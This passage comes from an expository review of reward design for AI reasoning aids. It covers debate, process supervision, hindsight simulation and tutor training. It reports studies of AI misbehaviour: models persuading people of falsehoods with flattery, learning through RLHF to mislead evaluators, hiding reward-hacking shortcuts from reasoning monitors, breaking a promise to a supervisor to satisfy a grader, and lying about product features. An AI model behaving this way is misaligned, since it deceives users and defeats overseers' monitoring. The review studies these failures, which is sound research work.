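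A stronger debater may also beat a weaker overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 Elo points stronger than the overseer, a gap at which the stronger of two chess players would score about 91%. They estimated 52% for debate and below 14% for each of their other three games. Even 52% is far too low for a reward that is supposed to remain reliable as systems improve.

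### Does truth persuade better than falsehood?

Debate relies on true answers being easier to defend than false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with one adviser and no opponent, which is how most people use a chatbot. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

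The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In its first four conversations with each participant, the model argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation the model always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how often it persuaded them.

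| Participants' starting point | Told the correct answers? | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People who weren't shown the correct answers followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Trust started high and fell only when participants saw proof of the adviser's errors. Even then, unsure participants followed an adviser with four known errors 61% of the time.

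Conversation increased participants' confidence more than their accuracy. Among the unsure participants who received feedback, average confidence in the answer to the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. A reward based on how sure users felt afterwards would have been high for these conversations.

In the pooled conversations where the adviser's record couldn't distort the comparison, models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. Nearly all of the difference came from people who were initially confident. People who were 50% confident in their answer were about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth, but at 90% confidence, models succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when arguing for the truth. Confidence was a weak safeguard, because participants were that confident in only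 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those were wrong.

Suppose a developer used these verdicts as a reward and wanted the lead of true answers to reach twice its standard error. That would take about 60 verdicts of each kind from judges at 90% confidence, but about 12,000 from judges at 50% confidence. The signal is weakest for people who don't know the answer, who are also the most likely to ask.

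The truth's advantage appeared only in conversation. When the adviser simply announced an answer, false answers were as persuasive as true ones. Discussion therefore seems to expose some bad arguments, which is encouraging for debate. But part of the effect may come from models abandoning their assigned position, which they did in 8% of conversations where it was false and in one of 1,467 where it was true. Without those conversations, the truth's overall lead fell just short of statistical significance, although its link with confidence remained.

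In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues tested human advisers, who were worse liars than GPT-5. The humans succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. They did worst when arguing for false answers they had rejected at the start. Experiments with human deceivers, such as Ought's, may therefore overstate the advantage honesty would have against a capable model.

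Models that opened with flattery were more likely to persuade the person, even after the researchers controlled for how much the person disagreed in their first message. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so the study can't show that flattery made the difference. If flattery does persuade people, training a model on the judge's verdict would reward it.

Participants had no money at stake, and the model argued for assigned answers instead of making honest mistakes, which may be easier or harder to spot. The experiments also never put two advisers in the same conversation, so they are stronger evidence against trusting a user's judgment alone than against debate. The models made false claims in 94% of the conversations in which they argued for wrong answers, and an opponent in a debate would have pointed those claims out.

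### Rewarding the steps instead of the result

A judge who can't assess a conclusion may still be able to assess how someone reached it. Ought argued early on that without outcomes to go by, a judge can evaluate only the process behind an answer and the arguments for and against it. Researchers call this process supervision, as distinct from outcome supervision, which rewards the final result regardless of how the system reached it.

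By 2022 Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant, around the same idea. Its staff argued that a system trained as a whole on human ratings can score as well by seeming helpful as by being helpful. They preferred to build a system from small parts with known jobs. In a system that checks whether a trial was double-blind, for example, one part might only decide whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo and return the phrase that supports its answer. A person can check that answer in seconds. Critics asked whether parts that were harmless on their own could still combine into a system with the wrong aims. Ought replied that smaller parts leave less room for hidden reasoning, but accepted that some training of whole systems was unavoidable.

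Mathematics offered an early way to compare feedback on each step with feedback on only the final answer, because both steps and answers can be marked right or wrong. If a model makes two mistakes that cancel out, outcome supervision still rewards it, because only the final answer is checked. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that the two methods produced similar numbers of wrong final answers on school problems. Getting sound reasoning as well required step-by-step feedback or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with correct final answers, their best methods cut the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0% in earlier work to 3.4%.

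For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then used each model to choose from 1,860 attempts at each problem in a harder set. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers. The labellers could recognise a bad step, but people may not be able to do so in advice about a career or an operation.

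Rewarding steps also requires seeing them, and a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways to score well without doing the task, such as making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

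If shortcuts increased in proportion to those signs, there were about 46 unmentioned shortcuts at the end for every 11 at the start. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would have seen a large apparent improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

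Unreliable written reasoning is less of a problem for a system built the way Ought proposed. If the second part receives only the phrase that the first part extracted, the answer depends on that phrase, and a false phrase will tend to make the answer wrong. A single model that writes out its reasoning can reach the answer some other way and still produce steps that a judge likes. A reasoning aid rewarded for careful-looking explanations could learn to write them without reasoning any more carefully.

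### From hidden texts to open questions

All of these experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can measure how often the judges are right. The experiments are good at exposing procedures that fail. If judges can't work out from extracts whether some activists are still at school, the same procedure is unlikely to help them decide whether a patient should have surgery.

Success in these experiments is harder to apply to other settings. The judges could have understood the story if they had read it, but a patient may need years of training to follow a dispute between surgeons. One of the two answers in the experiments is also always correct, whereas two surgeons can both be right about the medicine and still give a patient opposite advice. They may disagree about how much a small risk to her sight should count, which a quotation can't settle.

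Ought planned to close the gap in stages. Experts would first get whole books that the judge hadn't read, then the use of Google, then knowledge that takes a career to acquire. Questions about what people want or should do would come last. But the experimenters would lose their measure of accuracy at about the point where they reached the questions that matter.

Time is another limit. Conversations in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and participants gave their new answers immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. An adviser trained against human judges would also have far longer to find the judges' weaknesses than a contractor playing a dishonest expert.

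In factored evaluation, each judge sees only a fragment, so the patient at the top could receive the right answer about her eyes without understanding why it is right. Debate may help her understand more because she hears the arguments, but the main accuracy figures measure only whether judges chose correctly with the debate in front of them, not whether they could judge the next question without one.

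## Training on approval and training on simulated consequences

Rewarding a model for convincing its judge may make it more convincing without making it correct more often. Researchers can check for this by training the model on one measure, such as approval, and evaluating it on another, such as correctness or how a purchase turned out.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They wanted correct answers but trained the models on automatic proxies for the judgements people make after a few minutes of study.

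In the question-answering task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, picked one of two answers and argued for it. People could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements of this kind of argument, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies.

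In the programming task, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. In a pilot study, students wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest available tests and 0 otherwise.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
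|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, so the task-specific model's arguments did more harm than good to the people judging them. The evaluators were still careful, using their full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, and their tangled structure made the mistakes hard to find by reading. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

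The trained models did fool these evaluators, but these figures are poor evidence of how often a properly built reward would have the same effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report "major bugs" in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They discuss problems in all three set-ups, and when they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

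### Siding with the grader

A model can please its evaluators out of habit, because certain phrases and formats earned high rewards, or it can work out what they want and supply it. Both behaviours may produce identical outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for the second behaviour by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

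They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary tasks and compared how often each used the style, which can be called f:

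gap = P(f | grader likes f, users don't) − P(f | users like f, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents had to describe a conflict between the two sets of preferences, because a model that learned only about the grader's might act as if users shared them. Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognised that as a test.

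Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less.

In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. The gap was smaller for an early snapshot, which broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time.

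The method also detected models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

All the evidence of a rise during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model would be hard to interpret. None of this evidence concerns advice, but it matters for a reasoning aid because a model that has learned to satisfy its grader may give sound advice only where it believes that someone will check how the advice turned out. If so, improving the reward would improve the model's behaviour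 in training but might not improve it elsewhere.

### Foresight and hindsight

When someone rates advice before acting on it, her rating depends partly on how she expects it to turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on approval goes wrong because an assistant can get a higher rating by raising her hopes. The evaluators in *When Your AIs Deceive You* have only partial information about what the assistant did, but an evaluator who has seen everything can still be wrong about what will happen next. The remedy in *RLHS* is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a model simulates what the user does and how it turns out, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing that outcome.

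To state this precisely, let s be the true state of the world, such as which features a television has, and let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts on z. Then

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from her own beliefs

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a world model

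A world model predicts outcomes, and here it must do so without seeing the conversation. The advice affects z, and therefore what she does, in both formulas, but it affects the beliefs she uses to judge the result only in the foresight value.

Suppose a television has a 20% chance of having the 8K resolution that a customer needs. Buying it is worth 0.8 to her if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant tells her that it certainly does, she becomes 95% sure and buys it. The foresight value, calculated from her belief, is 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.71. The hindsight value, calculated from the true odds, is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.64. If the assistant tells her the truth, she doesn't buy it and both values are 0. Lying therefore earns more reward than telling the truth if the assistant is trained on foresight value, but less if it is trained on hindsight value.

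The world model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If its estimate of the chance were 40%, the purchase would score −0.28, and lying would still be the worse option. Nothing the assistant told the customer could change that estimate, because the world model doesn't receive those statements as input.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a comparison between two assistants gets closer to the truth as the evaluator sees further ahead. The part she hasn't seen after N steps can change the comparison by at most

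γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst scores that a single step can have. Suppose each month is worth between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, so that two assistants can differ by at most 20 in total. After a year, the unseen months could still account for a difference of about 5, and after four years for about 0.1. The bound shrinks quickly in theory, but four years is a long wait, which is the reason for simulating the outcome. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the simulation.

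### A shop with hidden features

Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly in a simulated online shop. The shop offers three versions of a product, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees a table showing whether each feature is present, absent or unspecified. The customer doesn't see the table or, in some versions of the experiment, the prices. She has one absolute requirement, and she may also want the cheapest product that meets it.

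A purchase has a utility of −1 if the product fails the requirement. If it meets the requirement, the utility is

lowest price among the products that meet the requirement / price paid

Leaving without buying is worth 0. In one example, the customer needs an 8K television. Televisions A and C have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Television B costs $1,010, but its resolution is unspecified. If B turns out not to have 8K, buying C is worth 1, buying A 1,438/1,860 = 0.77, and buying B −1. A chatbot trained on immediate approval told the customer that B had 8K and was the cheapest choice, and she bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

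Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, simulated the customer and the outcomes and supplied the ratings. In each of 11,000 comparisons, the simulated customer visited two shops, made its decisions and chose the service it preferred. In the approval condition, it chose right after the conversations. With "partial hindsight", it learned whether its purchase met the requirement before choosing, and with "oracle hindsight", it had all the information.

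The table shows results for chatbots based on Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the chatbot keeps producing new replies and a reward model scores them. DPO trains the chatbot directly on a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate approval | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
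| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate approval | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase scores below −1 and leaving scores 0, a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of these customers bought something that didn't meet their one requirement. Yet they gave the service nearly the highest possible rating. PPO did more damage than DPO, perhaps because a chatbot that can keep trying new replies finds more ways to please customers. Partial hindsight brought the utility above zero but left it far below 1.

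The effects extended slightly beyond the shop. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, a Llama-3-8B chatbot averaged 0.44 on questions about invented facts before training, 0.43 after approval training and 0.50 after hindsight training.

### Two hundred shoppers

The human study had 200 participants and ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate approval and ten used one trained with partial hindsight, both based on Llama-3-8B. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. Liang and colleagues used the returns to measure regret.

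| | Trained on approval | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The difference between the immediate ratings could easily be due to chance. A developer who compared the two chatbots by customers' ratings at the end of the chat would have found no clear difference between them, although one of them left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings had no significant correlation with utility for the approval-trained chatbot, but they did for the other, presumably because its customers had a more accurate idea of what they were buying.

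This is strong evidence that people can approve of a chatbot's replies without benefiting from them, but the setting made the problem unusually easy to fix. Instead of typing their own questions, participants chose between asking about the feature, asking about the price and making a decision, and they got replies that the chatbots had generated in advance. All ten people in a group could therefore see the same few sentences, so the study is closer to a comparison of ten pairs of scripts than to one of 200 independent conversations. The hindsight-trained chatbot was still consistently ahead across the scenarios.

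The researchers also told each shopper what she needed, whereas a patient considering eye surgery would have to work that out. The shoppers learned the outcome immediately, in a study that typically took five minutes, and it was an indisputable fact about the product. The chatbots were small, and a more capable one might please users in subtler ways.

### When the simulated outcome is wrong or incomplete

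Hiding the advice from the world model protects the customer from inflated hopes, but the assistant still influences what she chooses. Suppose the world model in the earlier example wrongly puts the chance of 8K at 70%. Buying now scores 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.26, while leaving scores 0, so the assistant scores higher by telling whatever lie gets her to buy. With these payoffs, this happens whenever the world model's estimate is above 56%.

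Liang and colleagues reason that the assistant has no incentive to distort errors that are independent of its advice. That is correct, but the assistant can still steer people towards options that the simulator overrates. Random errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but consistent ones wouldn't. For example, if a world model had learned about eye surgery largely from clinics' advertising, it might simulate too few patients who see halos afterwards, and an assistant trained on its outcomes would learn to recommend surgery too often.

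The experiments are only modestly reassuring about this. Utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes instead of the large model, which was more accurate. But in the shop, simulating an outcome mostly means checking a purchase against a list of features, and nobody has such a list for an operation or a career.

The simulated customers seemed realistic. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and Llama-3.1-70B's choice of shop matched the majority's every time. With only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be about 75%, and matching the majority of 30 people is easier than predicting one person's choice.

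Accurate hindsight can still omit important information. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A had them and cost $950, B had them and cost $770, and the listing for C didn't say. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight told her that only A met her requirement, and she bought it. Her utility was 770/950 = 0.81, but partial hindsight would show her only that A had adjustable racks. She would never learn that B had them too, so the chatbot would not be penalized for hiding it. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure case. Similarly, participants in the human study who left without buying received no new information, so a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase would not have been penalized.

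Oracle hindsight fixes this in the shop by revealing the alternatives. But when a real patient turns down a treatment, nobody can check a simulator's description of what would have happened had she accepted it.

The assistant can still please the evaluator in two other ways. Its charm can raise her rating, because she sees the conversation as well as the outcome before she rates the service. It can also change what she wants, as Alice's assistant did, which the theory leaves out because it treats her preferences as fixed.

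### Rewarding what a reply leads to

Hindsight simulation follows the user past the end of the conversation. Another line of work looks ahead within it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, start from the observation that rewarding each reply separately discourages an assistant from asking questions, because a question rarely looks as helpful as an answer. They score each reply by the conversations it leads to:

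reward for a reply = average of R over simulated continuations

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement score

The task score compares the final result with a reference, such as the correct solution to a problem. The token term, scaled by λ, penalizes the amount that the user has to read and write. A language model gives the engagement score, from 0 to 1. A second language model plays the user, who has a goal that the assistant can't see.

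Suppose someone asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The assistant could write one immediately, guessing at the details, or it could ask which details matter. Say that the immediate program leads to a correct result in one continuation out of four, with a token penalty of 0.4 and an engagement score of 0.4, for a reward of 0.25. The question leads to a correct result in three out of four, with a penalty of 0.2 and an engagement score of 0.8, for a reward of 1.35. (The numbers are made up, but Wu and colleagues describe a case like this. A reward for immediate helpfulness preferred the guess, and the forward-looking reward preferred the question.)

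This formula weights engagement and success equally. If an assistant raised its engagement score by 0.6, its failure rate could rise by 60 percentage points without lowering its total reward. The formula also covers only the next few turns of the conversation. Wu and colleagues tested one to three future turns and found that two gave a good balance between benefits and drawbacks.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask clarifying questions. In one version, accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of tests that its code passed rose from 11% to 13%. Its interactivity rating in document editing rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100, but the training had rewarded almost exactly that. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the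 original model, but it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

In the human study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Those with the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those with the original model. Time is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the participants judged the quality of their own documents. Saving time is an odd goal for a reasoning aid, since an assistant that wrote the whole personal statement would save the most time.

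### Simulated users and real ones

All these methods rely on a simulated user, and an assistant can learn to exploit that user's quirks. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by training copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users, then trying the trained assistants with real people. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. Another was the same model after training on what real people had typed to chatbots. Two other models scored each conversation, and only the simulated user differed between training runs.

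| Assistant | Score with the role-played user | Score with the user model trained on real people | Wins against the untrained assistant, as judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user model based on real people | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-played user raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that same user and by 12 with the more realistic one, but produced no detectable improvement with 283 people. Role-played users tend to cooperate and write tidy messages, while real users leave things out, change direction and get annoyed. Giving the role-played user a personality and a real opening message helped somewhat on a benchmark built from real conversations, but using a larger model to play the user didn't help significantly. A larger version of the user model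 trained on real people did produce a better assistant.

Other researchers have seen similar exploitation in agents that carry out tasks. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares an agent trained with a simulated user whose replies varied very little with one trained with a more varied user. The first agent earned higher rewards sooner, but its real competence at the tasks declined. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) reports that simulated users also tend to agree with an assistant's mistakes, and that an assistant can learn to seek that agreement instead of completing the task. The paper proposes training the simulated user as well, to make it behave more like real people.

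CollabLLM also used a role-played user, but its human study found a benefit, which seems to contradict the result from Suh and colleagues. Several differences between the studies could explain this. CollabLLM's reward included a comparison with a reference answer, which may have limited how much the assistant could gain from a simulated user's quirks, whereas Suh and colleagues relied entirely on other models' judgments. CollabLLM also started from a larger assistant and asked people for ratings instead of choices between two replies.

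In 2026, researchers studying longer interactions mostly tried to make the simulated user more complex. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a progression from cooperative users with a clear task to vague, emotional ones with lasting personalities, and the rewards have become more elaborate to match. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the simulated user's thoughts and reactions become coaching notes on individual replies. The assistant learns from the notes during training but sees only the conversation when it writes replies. The notes help with credit assignment because they identify which replies went wrong.

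*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) goes further and tests a reward that comes from the simulated user itself. Assistants trained with its purpose-built simulated users met more checklist requirements than those trained with an ordinary role-player. However, the checklist measures the quality of the assistant's replies, and the simulated user's private reaction is to advice it hasn't yet acted on.

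## Training tutors against simulated students

A simulated student can take a test, which most simulated users can't. Developers can therefore reward a tutor for what the student can do after a lesson, without asking whether the student liked it. This has made reward designs more developed for tutoring than for any other form of reasoning support. Developers still have to decide what the test should contain and what the student may look at while taking it, and a tutor can exploit a bad choice of either.

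### The assistance dilemma

A tutor has to give a pupil enough help to get unstuck without doing the thinking for them. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called this the assistance dilemma in 2007. The right amount of help depends on what the pupil can already do, so it changes during a lesson.

Macina and colleagues give two reasons why language models usually help too much. Much of their training text consists of questions followed directly by answers. RLHF then rewards replies one at a time, which discourages models from asking questions.

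Developers could instead train a model to imitate good tutoring, but this can make it worse at mathematics. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model on tutoring dialogues that automatic judges had approved. Its score on a standard set of hard mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 66.0%. A copy that practised tutoring through reinforcement learning scored 73.6%.

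### Rewarding the right answer

Their reinforcement learning method, known as TutorRL, pairs a tutor with 7 billion parameters with a simulated student, the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The two discuss a mathematics problem for up to 16 turns. Afterwards the student attempts the same problem several times, with the whole conversation still in view. Other models judge whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether its guidance was helpful. The reward is

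r = s − λ · v

where s is the share of the student's attempts that are correct, v is 1 if any judge objects and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty.

Suppose a student solves a problem 60% of the time after good hints, but gets it right 95% of the time by copying when the tutor tells them the answer. Without a penalty for telling, the tutor's average reward is 0.95 for telling and 0.60 for hinting. A penalty of 0.75 reduces the reward for telling to 0.20 if the judges always notice. But if they notice only 40% of the time, telling still earns more than hinting, at 0.95 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.65 on average. The right penalty therefore depends on how much telling raises the score and how often the judges miss it, and developers know neither in advance.

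The table shows results on 500 new problems. LearnLM is a tutoring model from Google.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Dialogues that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| TutorRL, no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

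The tutor trained without a penalty gave away the solution in nine out of ten dialogues, despite instructions not to. Sometimes it disguised part of the answer as a question, such as "2+3=?". Its students improved more than those of the other TutorRL tutors, but copying an answer doesn't teach a student how to find it. LearnLM rarely gave away the solution, but its students hardly improved.

The penalty also gives only imprecise control. When λ was raised from 0.75 to 1, the share of dialogues in which the tutor gave away the solution rose from 10.6% to 18.4%, perhaps because training runs vary by chance. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would require a later test on different problems.

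### Testing the student on a new problem

In October 2026, Macina and colleagues described EDUARDO, a tutor they trained with a different test. The student is again Llama-3.1-8B, but after a lesson on one problem it has to solve a variant that uses the same method and has a different answer. For example, after a lesson on the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, the test might ask for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034, which is 50. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the variants and then solved each one without seeing its own intended answer. The researchers kept 8,671 pairs of problems.

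During the test, the student sees its own side of the conversation, but the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor said. The student model doesn't change during the lesson, so it has no other memory of what happened. The tutor can help only by getting the student to write down something useful.

The student attempts the new problem 16 times without a lesson and 16 times after one. The reward is based on the normalised learning gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

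gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

If the student is right 25% of the time before the lesson and 55% after it, the gain is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. A student who goes from 70% to 82% also has a gain of 0.40, because 12 points are 40% of the 30 that were available. If the student gets worse, the researchers leave out the division, so a fall from 70% to 60% counts as −0.10 instead of −0.33.

Sixteen attempts give only a rough estimate of the gain. At a 55% success rate after the lesson, chance variation in those attempts alone gives the 0.40 gain a standard error of about 0.17. Each training step uses 256 dialogues, which averages out much of this noise.

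A dialogue is rewarded for the student's improvement only if another model finds that everything the tutor stated was correct and that the tutor did not hand over the solution. If the dialogue fails either of these checks, or "gates", its reward is −0.2, however much the student improved. A tutor fails the second check if it names the key method before the student has tried anything, even in a question. For example, "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor out x.

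Long messages also reduce the tutor's reward. If every message is 300 tokens, twice the limit, the gain counts for half. A similar rule applies to the tutor's private reasoning.

TutorRL's penalty for telling students the answer had to outweigh the benefit of telling them. Under the new test, telling shouldn't bring any benefit, so Macina and colleagues could use the same fixed penalty for tutors with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

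### Behaviour that costs nothing

Macina and colleagues tested whether the gates are still needed when telling students the answer no longer increases the reward. They trained their smallest tutor with the full method and then three more times, each time leaving out one part. The last column of the table shows how often a model trained to score teaching scored the tutor's next message higher than the one a human teacher had written at the same point in a dialogue.

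| Version | Simulated gain | Dialogues that handed over the solution | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Without the new test problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, and the simulated gain was practically the same. If giving away the solution earns the same reward as teaching, the learning algorithm has no reason to replace one with the other. Macina and colleagues likewise note that training does not remove a behavior that isn't penalized.

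Telling the simulated student the answer works as well as teaching it, because the student can copy the tutor's working into its own messages, which it can still see during the test. In early versions, the tutor sometimes stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it. Copied working in the conversation is as useful to a language model as working it produced itself. People tend to remember more of what they work out themselves, but the simulated test can't measure that difference.

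The version that scored 13% in the table often ran out of space while reasoning and sent the student an empty message 27% of the time. An empty message can't give anything away, so the 13% is not a success. Each version also comes from a single training run of one small model, so only the large differences between versions mean much.

Simulated gain is also a poor way to compare tutors because simulated students improve even with bad ones. Before training, the smallest model sent empty messages 70% of the time, and its students still gained 0.10. Two older tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, while competent tutors produced gains of 0.19 to 0.29. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts during the conversation.

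One of those older tutors, a TutorRL model, scored 83%. In the original study, the versions trained with a penalty gave away the solution in 5–25% of dialogues. Their untrained base model scored 29% in that study and 93% in the newer one. These rates can't be compared across studies because the two teams used different judges and instructions, and the newer definition of giving away a solution seems to be much stricter.

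### What the tutor learned to do

The EDUARDO reward doesn't specify which teaching techniques to encourage, so changes in the tutor's behaviour show which techniques the reward favours. Macina and colleagues used another model to sort their largest tutor's messages into 13 kinds, before and after training. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9% of messages, and supplied answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. These drops are expected because the gates penalise telling.

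The tutor's requests for justification rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. When the tutor asks why a step works, the student writes out the reason, which is still available when the student faces the new problem. The gates alone don't explain the increase, because they would also have allowed more hints or analogies. But during training the tutor was told that students remember best what they put into their own words, so it didn't discover the technique entirely by itself.

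Good teachers also withdraw their support gradually, for example by setting a problem for the student to do alone. Training reduced the share of messages that set independent work to zero. The benefits of working alone appear over several problems, but each training dialogue covers only one before the test, so the reward comes too early to reflect them. To favour gradual withdrawal, training would have to continue with the same student for longer.

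Encouragement stayed at about 2% of messages because the reward doesn't depend on how the student feels. Unlike a simulated student, a pupil might give up when discouraged.

### Benchmark results

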